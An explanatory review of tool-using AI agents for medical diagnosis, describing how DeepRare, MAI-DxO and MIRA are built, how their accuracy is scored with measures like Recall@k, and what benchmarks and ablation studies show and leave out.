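# Tool-using AI agents for medical diagnosis and how their reliability and safety are assessed

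## What is a diagnostic agent, and what would make one reliable?

A diagnostic agent is a computer system that works through a patient's case step by step until it can name a likely disease. It is built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. At each step, the model chooses whether to search the medical literature, run an analysis, question the patient, order a test, or stop and give an answer. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, counted 557 studies of medical agents of all kinds between January 2022 and July 2026. Most used public benchmarks, simulations or old records, and few followed patients in ordinary care.

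### One patient, with and without tools

A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal becomes intoxicated on the ward because they drank hand sanitiser, which they have not mentioned.

A language model that answers from memory replies as soon as it reads the opening description, using only that description and what it learned in training. The withdrawal itself, an infection, or a drug side effect could each fit the description. The model may guess well, but it has no way to get the one fact that would show which explanation is right.

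In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) gave this case to two systems that could ask questions and order tests. OpenAI's o3 model, given a short instruction to ask, test and diagnose, focused on a toxic reaction to antibiotics. It ordered a brain MRI and an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) and reached the wrong diagnosis at a simulated cost of $3,431. The other system, Microsoft's MAI-DxO, makes a language model act as a panel of doctors. In the first round, the panel suggested that the patient might have found a poison inside the hospital, and it asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any test. The simulated patient admitted drinking it. A toxic-alcohol panel then showed raised acetone, which the body makes from the isopropyl alcohol in some sanitisers. MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis at a simulated cost of $795.

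An agent with a literature search could have gone further by looking for other causes of raised acetone. It would have found alcoholic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids that heavy drinkers sometimes develop. The agent could then have ordered a cheap test of the blood's acidity and moved that condition up or down its list based on the result. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine (2026)*, a taxonomy of medical agents, describes this kind of diagnostic reasoning in terms of plans, tool calls and explicit updates to hypotheses.

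Both of Microsoft's test systems could ask questions and order tests, so both were agents. The o3 run shows that a model with access to tests may still not look for evidence against its first idea. But this is one case, which the researchers picked to illustrate a pattern they had noticed while reviewing cases where the two systems disagreed. It doesn't measure how often either kind of run goes wrong.

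### The parts and their names

A tool is any outside program or source that the model can call. The model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result as text before choosing its next step. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025), a survey of medical conversation systems, uses the word only for deterministic programs such as drug-dose calculators, which do risky arithmetic so that a probabilistic model doesn't have to. Fan and colleagues also count guideline libraries, image-analysis models and patient-record queries. This wider sense is more useful for diagnosis because a bad search result can mislead an agent as badly as a calculation error.

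Many agents read the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital patient file, usually through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). FHIR is the common standard by which software reads and writes health records. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), for example, a test environment that runs on a FHIR server, some requests fetch laboratory results, medication orders or clinical notes. Others create prescriptions, referrals, appointments or messages to the patient, so an agent with this kind of access can hurt someone even if it never states a diagnosis.

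A multi-agent system divides the work among several model instances with different roles or tools. One instance might read scans while another looks for objections. MAI-DxO uses the same underlying model for every role. Microsoft claims that its new diagnosis tool, which also simulates a panel of clinical experts, is more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). Other systems that come up often are DeepRare, which ranks rare diseases from written symptoms or genetic data, and MIRA, which works inside an isolated EHR.

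A trajectory is the full log of one run: the reasoning text, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer. In the sanitiser case, the trajectory would show that the question came before the blood test. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on hospital records, logs every tool call in a replayable form, so its builders can check which parts of the chart an agent opened and whether the agent's report is based on them.

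Early diagnostic programs of the 1970s and early 1980s included MYCIN, which advised on antimicrobial treatment, and INTERNIST-I, which covered internal medicine. Doctors could follow their reasoning, but experts had to write and maintain all the medical knowledge the programs used. Later programs relied on machine learning to find patterns in data instead, mostly for single tasks such as reading retinal photographs. The first wave of medical agents built on language models arrived in 2024.

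### Why diagnosis is hard to score

Doctors usually start with a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings, and revise it as results come in. To score an agent's list, researchers need a reference standard, meaning the diagnosis they treat as correct, and choosing one can be difficult.

Differences in wording are the mildest problem. One physician might write "bacterial endocarditis" and another "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus", but both would treat the patient the same way. Nori and colleagues handled this with an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. The judge used a five-point scale written by physicians, and an answer counted as correct if it scored at least four, which meant that treatment would stay largely the same. A different cut-off would have produced a different accuracy figure from the same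 answers.

Information about a patient also emerges over time. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* describes a patient with two weeks of worsening confusion whose emergency team decided against repeating a brain scan. The next morning, the patient had two episodes of freezing during physiotherapy. Anyone reviewing the first evening's diagnosis knows about episodes that the emergency team did not know about when making it.

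The same thing happens whenever a study uses the diagnosis in the hospital's own files. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA's developers tested it on emergency cases and compared its answers with the diagnoses documented in the dataset. Hospital doctors settle on a discharge diagnosis after seeing days of results and how the patient responds to treatment. If an agent has to answer earlier, a mismatch may only mean that the evidence wasn't available yet. The file can also be wrong. *Framing diagnostic error* points out that some conditions have no confirmatory test, and that an error can stay hidden when several clinicians agree on it. An agent is then marked right for repeating the error and wrong for catching it.

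All this makes the harm from wrong diagnoses hard to count too. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known American estimate, which is that 795,000 people a year die or become permanently disabled because someone missed or delayed the diagnosis of a dangerous disease. The researchers counted about 13.7 million new cases a year of major vascular events, infections and cancers. Clinical studies suggested that misdiagnosis seriously harms about 4.4% of such patients, or roughly 600,000 people. Those three groups of disease account for 75.8% of all serious harm from misdiagnosis, so the researchers divided by 0.758 to get the total.

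The plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000, and more cautious assumptions lower the estimate to 549,000. The estimate is a debatable extrapolation. It uses incidence data from 2012 to 2014 and leaves out harm from needless tests and overdiagnosis. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* recounts that a separate estimate for emergency departments alone was heavily criticized because its main numbers came from only three primary studies. Even the cautious figure is very large, which explains much of the interest in machines that might diagnose more accurately.

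### Scoring a ranked list

The usual score for a differential diagnosis is Recall@k, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the system's first k suggestions. If an agent produces ten suggestions for each of five patients, its Recall@10 is the share of those patients whose correct diagnosis is among their ten suggestions.

| Patient | Place of the correct diagnosis | In the first 1? | In the first 3? | In the first 10? |
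|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 3rd | no | yes | yes |
| C | 2nd | no | yes | yes |
| D | 7th | no | no | yes |
| E | not on the list | no | no | no |
| Recall@k | | 1/5 = 20% | 3/5 = 60% | 4/5 = 80% |

The same five answers give a recall of 20%, 60% or 80% depending on k, so a recall figure can't be interpreted without its k. A large k also makes the system look better than it is, because a doctor can't investigate ten diseases at once. For patient D, the correct disease ranks below six wrong ones.

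A related score, the mean reciprocal rank, is the average across cases of one divided by the correct answer's place in the list. The five patients score 1, 1/3, 1/2, 1/7 and 0, which averages to about 0.40. The main system in *Rare-Disease Diagnosis on the ZebraMap Multimodal Case Report Dataset* reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.39 and a Recall@10 of 0.55 on 10,895 cases covering 1,727 rare diseases. In nearly half of those cases, the correct disease was not in the first ten.

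Neither score reflects why a disease is on the list. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), which presents a system for tracing the evidence behind a choice between two diseases, seems right to treat recall and traceable evidence as different competencies and to keep its own system and DeepRare out of a single accuracy table.

### Four things "reliable" can mean

Calling a diagnostic agent reliable can mean that its answer is right, that evidence supports its reasons, that it still behaves properly when someone repeats the run or a tool breaks, or that patients come to no harm. An agent can meet one of these standards and fail another. Fan and colleagues use a similar division (task performance, evidence traceability, process reliability and safety) and add clinical utility and validation at outside sites.

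A diagnostic agent's claim is supported only if its source exists, contains what the agent attributes to it, and applies to the patient. Suppose an agent correctly diagnoses hand-sanitiser poisoning but cites a published series of similar inpatients that doesn't exist. The answer would get full marks on an accuracy test, but a doctor reading it couldn't distinguish it from one that uses an equally convincing made-up citation to support a wrong diagnosis.

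A diagnosis can also be supported by accurate citations and still be wrong. For example, some antibiotics cause confusion, so an agent could cite genuine papers to attribute a patient's confusion to the antibiotic they are taking when the cause is something else. In the ZebraMap results, support and correctness moved in opposite directions when a variant of the system drew on supporting cases. Its citation coverage rose to 99.6%, while its mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.39 to 0.35.

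An agent can cite evidence accurately and still give unfaithful reasoning, meaning that its stated reasons did not produce its answer. For example, it might cite the acetone result even though a mention of sanitiser in a nurse's note had determined its answer before the result came back. Checking the citations would reveal no error, but the explanation would mislead anyone trying to predict what the agent will do when there is no such note.

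*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently an agent performs when it repeats the same task. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, its consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that diagnoses a case correctly in five out of five runs scores 1, while one that succeeds in four scores only 0.36. An agent that gets the diagnosis wrong all five times also scores 1, so consistency is useful only when the agent is also accurate.

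They also use fault injection, which means deliberately causing errors, such as a tool timeout, and comparing accuracy with and without them. In the sanitiser case, a sound agent would retry a failed request for the toxic-alcohol panel or report that it has no result, while a fragile one might carry on as if the panel had come back normal. Across 15 models released over about two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. The tasks were general web research and customer service, so the result is a reason to test medical agents this way, but it doesn't show how they would perform.

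Of the four, harm is the hardest to infer from a test score. In the inpatient study with the confused patient, 52 of 347 patients (15%) had a diagnostic error; 43 of them came to some harm and nine came to none. Patients can also be harmed when the diagnosis is correct, if the agent reaches it a day late or through an unnecessary invasive test. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1% still has an excellent average.

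The people around the agent also affect whether an error reaches the patient. Ardic's (2026) short review of clinical agents treats human oversight as a safeguard for deployment, not an ability of the agent. The agent can help by deferring, which means handing a case to a human instead of answering. Deferral works only if the agent has some sense of when it is likely to be wrong, so its confidence needs to be calibrated. When it reports 80% confidence, it should be right about 80% of the time.

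Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement for a human. In diagnosis, its usefulness as an assistant depends on the doctor noticing its failures. Doctors may not always do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

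## How is a diagnostic agent built, and what does each part add?

DeepRare, MAI-DxO and MIRA each combine a language model with ordinary software, but they differ greatly in how much the model decides. DeepRare's developers fixed the order of nearly every step. In MAI-DxO, the model chooses in each round whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis, and in MIRA it can call any of its tools at any point. A fixed order makes it easier to trace an error to its source, so DeepRare is the most useful of the three to examine part by part.

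### DeepRare: from a doctor's note to a list of candidates

*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, a system with three layers. The central layer is the host, a language model that reads the collected evidence and writes the lists of diagnoses. The default host is DeepSeek-V3, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers. The host has a memory bank that starts empty and stores whatever the searches and tools return. The second layer consists of six agent servers, programs that fetch and analyse information. Each server runs a particular group of tools and returns the results as text. The outermost layer consists of the sources, including the PubMed literature database, catalogues of rare diseases and a bank of 67,795 earlier cases.

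One published case involved a patient with long-sightedness, astigmatism, poor vision and an abnormal fundus (the back of the eye). The researchers also had genetic data for this patient. The correct diagnosis was optic atrophy 1, an inherited disease of the optic nerve.

DeepRare first translates the doctor's note into terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 terms for abnormal findings. A language model extracts the findings from the note, then in a second pass rewords them in standard medical English, so that "dark complexion" becomes "hyperpigmentation of the skin". A text encoder converts each phrase into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and DeepRare picks the HPO term whose numbers are most similar. If no term reaches a similarity of 0.8, DeepRare drops the finding.

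This step can introduce errors. Five physicians reviewed the terms for 366 records and judged 13.1% of the results incorrect, compared with 58.4% for DeepSeek-V3 with a single direct instruction. At that rate, about one patient in eight starts with a faulty description. In one record, "recurrent hypoglycemia after birth with convulsions" lost the word "recurrent". In another, the model inferred sepsis from an autoinflammatory syndrome. The HPO terms then serve as the query for every search at this stage. The host receives the original note again when it makes its diagnosis, so it may detect a lost detail, but only after DeepRare has searched without it.

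The knowledge searcher looks up the patient's terms on the general web and in medical sources, and by default takes the top five pages from each source. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, summarises each page and discards any that aren't about medicine. The model is instructed to check only whether a page is medical, so a page about an unrelated disease would pass.

Meanwhile, the case searcher looks for earlier patients with similar terms. It takes the 50 nearest matches and re-ranks them with a model trained on PubMed search logs. A language model then judges, yes or no, whether an earlier patient probably has the same disease as the current one. A wrong "yes" gives the host a misleading precedent, and a wrong "no" removes a useful one.

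The phenotype analyser adds suggestions from PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, two existing programs that each take HPO terms and return five possible diseases. It also prompts a language model for five suggestions based only on its training. The agent server turns each suggestion into a plain sentence stating which tool identified which disease, with the tool's confidence score if there is one. The host then uses this evidence to write a tentative list of five diseases.

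### Adding the genes

For the patient with the eye disease, DeepRare also received a file listing the places where their protein-coding DNA differs from a reference sequence. Such a file often contains thousands of variants, nearly all harmless. Exomiser, an established program for ranking variants, filters out those that are common in the population and most of those outside the coding regions. It scores the rest by how damaging they look and by how well the diseases linked to each gene match the patient's HPO terms. A bad HPO term can therefore distort the gene ranking as well as the searches.

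The host then revises its tentative list, with instructions to prioritize Exomiser's results and treat the symptoms as supporting evidence.

For this patient, Exomiser ranked a blood disorder first and didn't include optic atrophy 1 in its top five diseases. DeepRare ranked optic atrophy 1 first. It cited a variant that cuts short the protein made by the OPA1 gene, presumably listed further down in Exomiser's output, and noted that this gene fits the eye findings. The blood disorder dropped to fourth because it didn't explain those findings. A language model can add this sort of judgement to a scoring formula.

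DeepRare ranked the correct diagnosis only third for another patient, who had delayed speech, general developmental delay and a small head caused by Coffin-Siris syndrome 4. The host had replaced Exomiser's third suggestion, a predisposition to tumours, with Coffin-Siris syndrome, which involves the same gene and fits the child much better. But it left Exomiser's other four suggestions in place, including the two wrong ones at the top.

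In a third case, the host kept a gene variant that a public database labels benign or likely benign, because Exomiser scored it highly and the kidney findings fitted. The gene was correct, although DeepRare ranked a different disease of the same gene first. Overriding the database entry helped in this case, but doing so could promote a harmless variant in another patient.

### Self-reflection

Before checking its list, DeepRare converts each disease name into an entry in Orphanet or OMIM, two catalogues of rare and genetic diseases. It applies the 0.8 rule again and drops any candidate without a close match. This could remove a correct diagnosis because its name is worded oddly or the disease is too new to be in the catalogues.

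The knowledge searcher then runs a second time, searching for descriptions of each candidate disease rather than starting from the patient's findings as it did before. The host can then compare the patient with these descriptions.

In self-reflection, the host judges its own suggestions. It receives the patient's findings, the similar cases and the newly collected literature for a proposed disease, and states whether the diagnosis is correct or incorrect. It then summarises the patient's case, explains the verdict and lists the supporting evidence. If the host rejects every candidate, DeepRare starts over with a greater search depth, which means it fetches more pages. Otherwise, the host writes a final ranking with reasons and references. Software then removes links that don't respond, but this check shows only that the remaining pages exist.

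Slightly simplified, Zhao and colleagues' notation for the whole process is:

```
P  ← terms(T)
M  ← M ∪ search(P, N) ∪ cases(P, N) ∪ tools(P)
D′ ← host(P, M)
D″ ← host(rank(G), D′, M)
M  ← M ∪ search(normalise(D″))
D  ← reflect(D″, P, G, T, M)
if D = ∅:  N ← N + ΔN, and go back to the first line
(D, R) ← host(D, P, G, T, M)
```

T is the free text, P the patient's HPO terms, G the gene file, M the memory bank and N the search depth. The arrow means "becomes", ∪ means "together with", and ∅ is an empty list. D′ is the tentative list, D″ the list after the gene analysis, D the list left after self-reflection, and R the written reasons. If the patient has no gene data, D″ is the same as D′.

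The loop restarts only if the host rejects every diagnosis, so one plausible wrong diagnosis is enough to end the search. The same model writes and judges the list of diagnoses, and its only new information when judging is the literature from the second search. If that search returns poor pages, the model has little useful new evidence for self-reflection.

The host is instructed to give its verdict first and its reasoning afterwards. Unless it does some hidden reasoning before writing, the reasons it gives can't have influenced the verdict, so they are weak evidence of how it reached that verdict.

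The final instructions then require five diseases, however many candidates remain, and all five must be rare. A patient with a common illness therefore can't get the right diagnosis, so the researchers built an optional screening program. In a test on 1,227 patients with rare diseases and 4,825 people who were healthy or had common ones, the program recognised 86% of the rare cases and missed the other 14%, who would not have reached the diagnostic steps.

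### What the parts of DeepRare contribute

Researchers measure what a part contributes by ablation, which means removing or replacing the part and repeating the test. The most basic ablation removes everything except the model. On public datasets, GPT-4o had an average Recall@1 of 26.11% alone and 54.67% as DeepRare's host model. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 26.99% to 56.94%.

These averages make the improvement look larger than it was for most patients because they count every dataset equally, so a collection of 40 cases has as much influence as one with 2,283. Counting each patient equally across all 5,426 cases in the seven public datasets gives about 26% for GPT-4o alone and 40% inside DeepRare. That gain of 13 points is still substantial, but it is less than half the gain in the averages.

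Most of the difference comes from small datasets where the case bank helps greatly. Zhao and colleagues tested partial versions of the system on four public datasets using GPT-4o. They did the same with DeepSeek-V3 on patients from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai whose diseases don't appear in the case bank.

| Test set | Cases | Model alone | With case search | With tools and self-reflection | Full system |
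|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 40 | 2.5% | 62.5% | 42.5% | 72.5% |
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 35.5% | 70.0% | 36.9% | 73.2% |
| LIRICAL | 370 | 31.1% | 41.4% | 39.5% | 51.6% |
| HMS | 88 | 47.7% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Xinhua, diseases not in the case bank | 153 | 26.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% | 37.3% |

*Recall@1 for partial and complete versions of DeepRare.*

On MME, case search alone raised GPT-4o's correct answers from 1 to 25 out of 40. The researchers had removed exact duplicates from the case bank, but they acknowledge that it still contained very similar cases for MME and RAMEDIS. A large part of DeepRare's advantage on these two collections therefore comes from looking up a near match. This can be a legitimate way to diagnose, since doctors also look for precedents, and a hospital whose patients resemble those in the bank would benefit from it.

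On HMS, which comes from a German outpatient clinic, case search made no difference to Recall@1, but the full system got six more patients right than the model alone. The Xinhua row is probably the best guide to what DeepRare adds when the disease is unfamiliar, with 57 correct answers instead of 40. Case search helped a little even there, because it found diseases with similar symptoms. In every row, the full system did better than either partial version, so the parts seem to complement each other.

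The contribution of self-reflection is less clear. Zhao and colleagues report that case retrieval, web knowledge and self-reflection each improve the results, but their detailed tables don't separate self-reflection from the tools. On RAMEDIS, adding both raised Recall@1 by about one point but lowered Recall@5 from 61.1% to 55.4%, so about 35 fewer patients had the correct diagnosis among the first five. Self-reflection may have rejected some correct candidates, or suggestions from the tools may have crowded them out. Distinguishing between these explanations would require running the system with the tools on and self-reflection off.

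The gene analysis has a clearer effect. On 168 Xinhua patients, adding genetic data raised Recall@1 from 39.9% to 69.1%. Much of this improvement depends on Exomiser, a program that existed before DeepRare, since Exomiser alone reached 55.9%.

Zhao and colleagues also tried five hosts, and the choice affected scores on at least one dataset much more than it affected the average. The averages ranged from 50.4% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57.2% with DeepSeek-V3, so the paper's conclusion that the choice has "minimal impact" is roughly true of them. But on RAMEDIS, the system scored 73.2% with GPT-4o and 49.7% with Gemini, even though Gemini was the best host on MME and on the largest dataset. A hospital that changed the host based on the average could get a much worse system for its own patients.

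A model that performs better alone does not necessarily make a better host. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 when each worked alone (33.0% against 27.1%) but lower when each was the host inside DeepRare (53.8% against 57.2%).

All five host models are old. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the most recent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Current models know more and have less room to improve, so we can't assume that DeepRare would double their scores too. The case bank and the gene analysis seem most likely to remain useful, since they supply information about particular patients that a model can't be expected to have learned.

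### MAI-DxO: one model in five roles

MAI-DxO starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to decide what else to find out, whereas DeepRare looks for a disease that fits the findings it receives. MAI-DxO can't search the literature, so its medical knowledge comes from the model's training.

Nori and colleagues gave MAI-DxO's simulated panel five members. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, with their probabilities, and updates it after every new finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate those diseases. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could prove it wrong. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests when they would work as well, and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to reveal much. Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning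 is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or gives a diagnosis. It is supposed to give a diagnosis only when its certainty passes a threshold. In one version, a budget tracker estimates the cost of each test, and the panel can cancel tests after seeing the estimate. In another version, several panels work on the case independently and another panel chooses among their answers.

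Dr. Hypothesis suspected a poison in the hand-sanitiser case. More generally, the researchers credit Dr. Stewardship with making the panel consider whether a question could replace a test, and Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger with making the panel change course when the evidence didn't fit. However, the versions they tested differ only in whether they include questions, tests, budgets and multiple panels. None leaves out an individual doctor, so each role's contribution is unknown.

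When the underlying model is strong, the panel's main benefit is lower testing costs. With OpenAI's o3, the average cost of testing fell from $7,850 to $4,735, while accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.9%, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. Weaker models gained more accuracy. Nori and colleagues suggest that the roles give a weak model structure it lacks and add some discipline to a strong one. The smaller accuracy gain with a strong model is another reason to be careful about assuming that DeepRare's gains carry over to newer models.

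The panel can go wrong at the start if the right disease isn't among Dr. Hypothesis's three. Dr. Test-Chooser chooses tests to tell those three apart, so the results may never point to a disease that isn't on the list. Dr. Challenger is there to prevent this, but the same model plays both roles and may overlook the same disease in both. The probabilities are the model's own estimates, and if they are too high, the panel stops early. Dr. Stewardship can also veto an expensive test that would have settled the diagnosis, and accuracy fell as the researchers tightened the budget.

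Some errors could come from the test environment instead. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and answers the panel's requests. If the panel orders a test that the original case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result without marking it as invented. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged only eight as potentially problematic, so this is probably a small source of error. But a misleading invented result could lead the panel in the wrong direction even if its reasoning was sound, and nothing the panel can see would show why.

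### MIRA: one agent inside a patient record

MIRA, described in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026), is a single agent that runs on GPT-4o. It works with a simulated hospital record and can place orders in it. It starts with only the patient's main complaint, then chats with a simulated patient, a second language model that answers from the history in a real patient's notes. MIRA can call tools at any point.

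Four of the agent's eleven tools order laboratory tests and imaging, including 246 blood tests, 28 urine tests and 176 microbiology tests. Others request a physical examination, prescribe drugs, search for a procedure, schedule it, or look up earlier medical records. The records tool was available only for patients with pancreatic cancer. More than 80,000 of the 85,000 options are procedure codes. The Plan tool sends the whole conversation to a stronger reasoning model, o1-preview, which returns a list of next steps. The Admission tool records a diagnosis, admits the patient and ends the run.

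To order a test, MIRA fills in a form in the FHIR format and sends it to a local server, which returns data from the real patient's file. In an example from Kather's (2026) supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, MIRA requests a chest CT for a patient with cough, fever and breathlessness. The server returns the radiologist's written report, which describes a dense area in the left upper lung. MIRA never receives the scan itself, so it would inherit any mistake in the report.

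As MIRA fills in a form, the software restricts it to a permitted list of entries, so it can't order a blood test that doesn't exist. A language model writes its output in small pieces called tokens, and the software blocks any token that would lead to an entry outside the list. There are too many procedures for such a list, so MIRA has to describe the one it wants in words, search an index for codes with a similar meaning and choose one of the results.

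This guarantees that an order is valid, but not that it suits the patient. A physician who checked 468 of MIRA's prescriptions found the wrong route of administration in 15, even though every route came from the permitted list. MIRA also prescribed the same anti-nausea drug twice to one patient. Kather's supplement proposes further safeguards, such as a time lock against duplicate orders, a second agent that checks prescriptions against official drug information, and a rule that no order takes effect until a doctor approves it.

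The design also affects what MIRA can learn from a test. If it orders a test that the real doctors never did, the server returns a message that no result is available. In the chest CT example, this happened for albumin and for two markers used to check for inflammation and blood clots. Nori and colleagues tried the same approach in early trials of their own evaluation but dropped it because they found that the agent could infer from a missing result which lines of enquiry the real doctors hadn't followed. They had the gatekeeper invent results instead, which removes that hint but introduces made-up data. Neither choice is clearly better, and in both cases the agent sees something that it wouldn't see in a hospital.

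Access to old records can also change an agent's behaviour. MIRA requested a physical examination in 97.1% of cases overall, but least often in pancreatic cancer, where it could read the results of earlier scans and biopsies. Ferber and colleagues think this information probably caused it to skip the examination. That may be harmless if the patient has come in for planned surgery, but it would be a problem if the record were out of date.

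MIRA has no literature search, so it can't look up a guideline that has changed since its model's training. When the study came out, The Decoder noted that MIRA's models were already outdated. MIRA also has no counterpart to DeepRare's self-reflection or to Dr. Challenger. It usually calls Plan again after new results arrive, which lets it revise its diagnosis, but it isn't required to look for evidence against that diagnosis before it calls Admission. It had no discharge option in the main experiments, only in a separate one on patients with pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung.

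## How accurate are these systems in tests, and what do the tests leave out?

DeepRare, MAI-DxO and MIRA have each named the right disease more often than the doctors in the same study, by margins ranging from about 10 to more than 60 percentage points. Much of that variation probably has more to do with how the researchers chose the cases and what they let the doctors look up than with the systems.

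### DeepRare on published cases and hospital patients

DeepRare's accuracy depends heavily on where a case comes from. Zhao and colleagues gave it each patient's findings as HPO terms, without genetic data, and GPT-4o then looked for the correct disease in its list of five. These are four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the cases | Cases | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | research papers | 40 | 78% |
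| MyGene2 | reports uploaded by scientists or patients | 146 | 74% |
| Xinhua | a hospital in Shanghai | 975 | 58% |
| MIMIC-IV-Rare | a hospital in Boston | 1,875 | 29% |

Hospital patients are often less typical and less well documented than the patients in research papers. MIMIC-IV-Rare is drawn from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. DeepRare's first three suggestions included the right disease for only 37% of patients in this dataset (Recall@3). Some of these patients may have come to hospital for another reason, which would make the rare disease hard to see in their findings. DeepRare still beat every other method on this dataset, so the low score is due to the records as well as the system.

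Accuracy also varied by specialty, from 66% for diseases of the kidneys and urinary system to 31% for lung diseases. A lung clinic could therefore expect lower accuracy than the overall average.

Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five doctors who each had at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. They started with 200 Xinhua patients and dropped 37 because the doctors thought the outpatient notes contained too little information. For the remaining 163, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 64.4% of cases, against an average of 54.6% for the doctors. It ranked the right disease in its top five in 78.5% of cases, against 65.6% for the doctors.

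The doctors could use search engines and reference works, but not AI. They received the same list of HPO terms as DeepRare, so they couldn't examine the patient or ask follow-up questions. The inputs were equal, but DeepRare's designers built it to read lists of standard terms. The Recall@5 comparison is also slightly unfair to the doctors, who could name fewer than five diseases when they felt confident. Recall@1 doesn't have this problem, so DeepRare's ten-point lead there is the better figure. The result, which Zhao and colleagues call a landmark, is good evidence that DeepRare interprets a list of findings better than these five specialists, but that is a narrower skill than diagnosing patients.

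Among the 168 Xinhua patients with gene data, DeepRare correctly diagnosed 69.1% and Exomiser 55.9%, a difference of about 22 patients. Adding gene data also helped at a second hospital, Hunan Children's, where it raised Recall@1 from 33.3% to 63.6% on 162 patients. But genetic testing had confirmed the diagnosis of every patient in both groups. Some people with a suspected rare disease get no answer from genetic testing, and these results don't measure how often a system would name a gene for them anyway.

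### SDBench, where every test has a price

The hand-sanitiser case came from SDBench (Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark), which Microsoft researchers built to test agents that have to ask for information. The 2025 version used 304 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The gatekeeper releases facts only when the agent asks for them specifically, and it invents results for tests that the real doctors never did. Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe the same arrangement in *SDBench*, the page that accompanies the 2026 version.

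On the judge's five-point scale, a 5 means the answer is identical to the reference or more specific. A 4, the lowest score that counts as correct, means the answer identifies the core disease but misses a secondary detail. A 3 means the answer has the right general category but gets the cause or site badly wrong, which would change what doctors do next. Counting a 3 as incorrect is sensible, since a doctor who acted on it could order the wrong tests or misjudge the patient's prospects.

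To estimate costs, Nori and colleagues counted $300 for each round of questions and examination. A language model converted each test order into an American billing code, and software looked up the price in a large health system's 2023 price list. This worked for more than 98% of tests, and a model estimated the price of the rest. The totals leave out pain, risk and waiting time, so they are useful mainly for comparing one agent with another.

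An agent's accuracy should be reported with its cost, because an agent can often improve its accuracy by spending more. One low-budget configuration of MAI-DxO got 79.9% of cases right at an average cost of $2,396, while the version with several panels got 85.5% right but cost $7,184.

The 2025 preprint became known for a different comparison, in which MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as doctors. The 21 doctors practised in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Their average accuracy was 19.9%, and the best doctor reached 41%.

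The doctors scored low partly because NEJM picks cases that are difficult and instructive. All 21 doctors were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and in practice they would refer many such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues also told them not to use search engines or any other online medical source, partly because the published answers are online. The doctors spent about 12 minutes on each case. Their score therefore measures how well a generalist does alone and from memory on a case that might occupy a hospital team for days. The researchers ask whether a system with this breadth should be compared with a single doctor or with a team of generalists and specialists.

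The version published in *Science* in October 2026 partly addressed this problem by letting the doctors use reference materials. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the hard NEJM cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

The doctors scored much higher on hard cases than the 20% in the preprint, though reference materials may not explain all of the difference. MAI-DxO still has a very large lead. The emergency result matters more for ordinary care, and there MAI-DxO's score is 1.7 times the doctors', down from 2.3 times on the hard cases. Oddly, qualified doctors got fewer than half of the typical emergency cases right. Either these cases are harder than they sound, or using a text interface and having to commit to a precise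 final diagnosis made the doctors less accurate than they would be on a ward.

### MIRA on emergency cases

Ferber and colleagues tested MIRA on 574 MIMIC-IV patients. Each patient had one of eight conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall), pancreatitis, pneumonia, a urinary tract infection, a blood clot in the lung, or pancreatic cancer. MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 88.9% of cases. It missed 2 of 148 cases of appendicitis but was right in only 72.4% of pneumonia cases and 77.6% of urinary tract infections.

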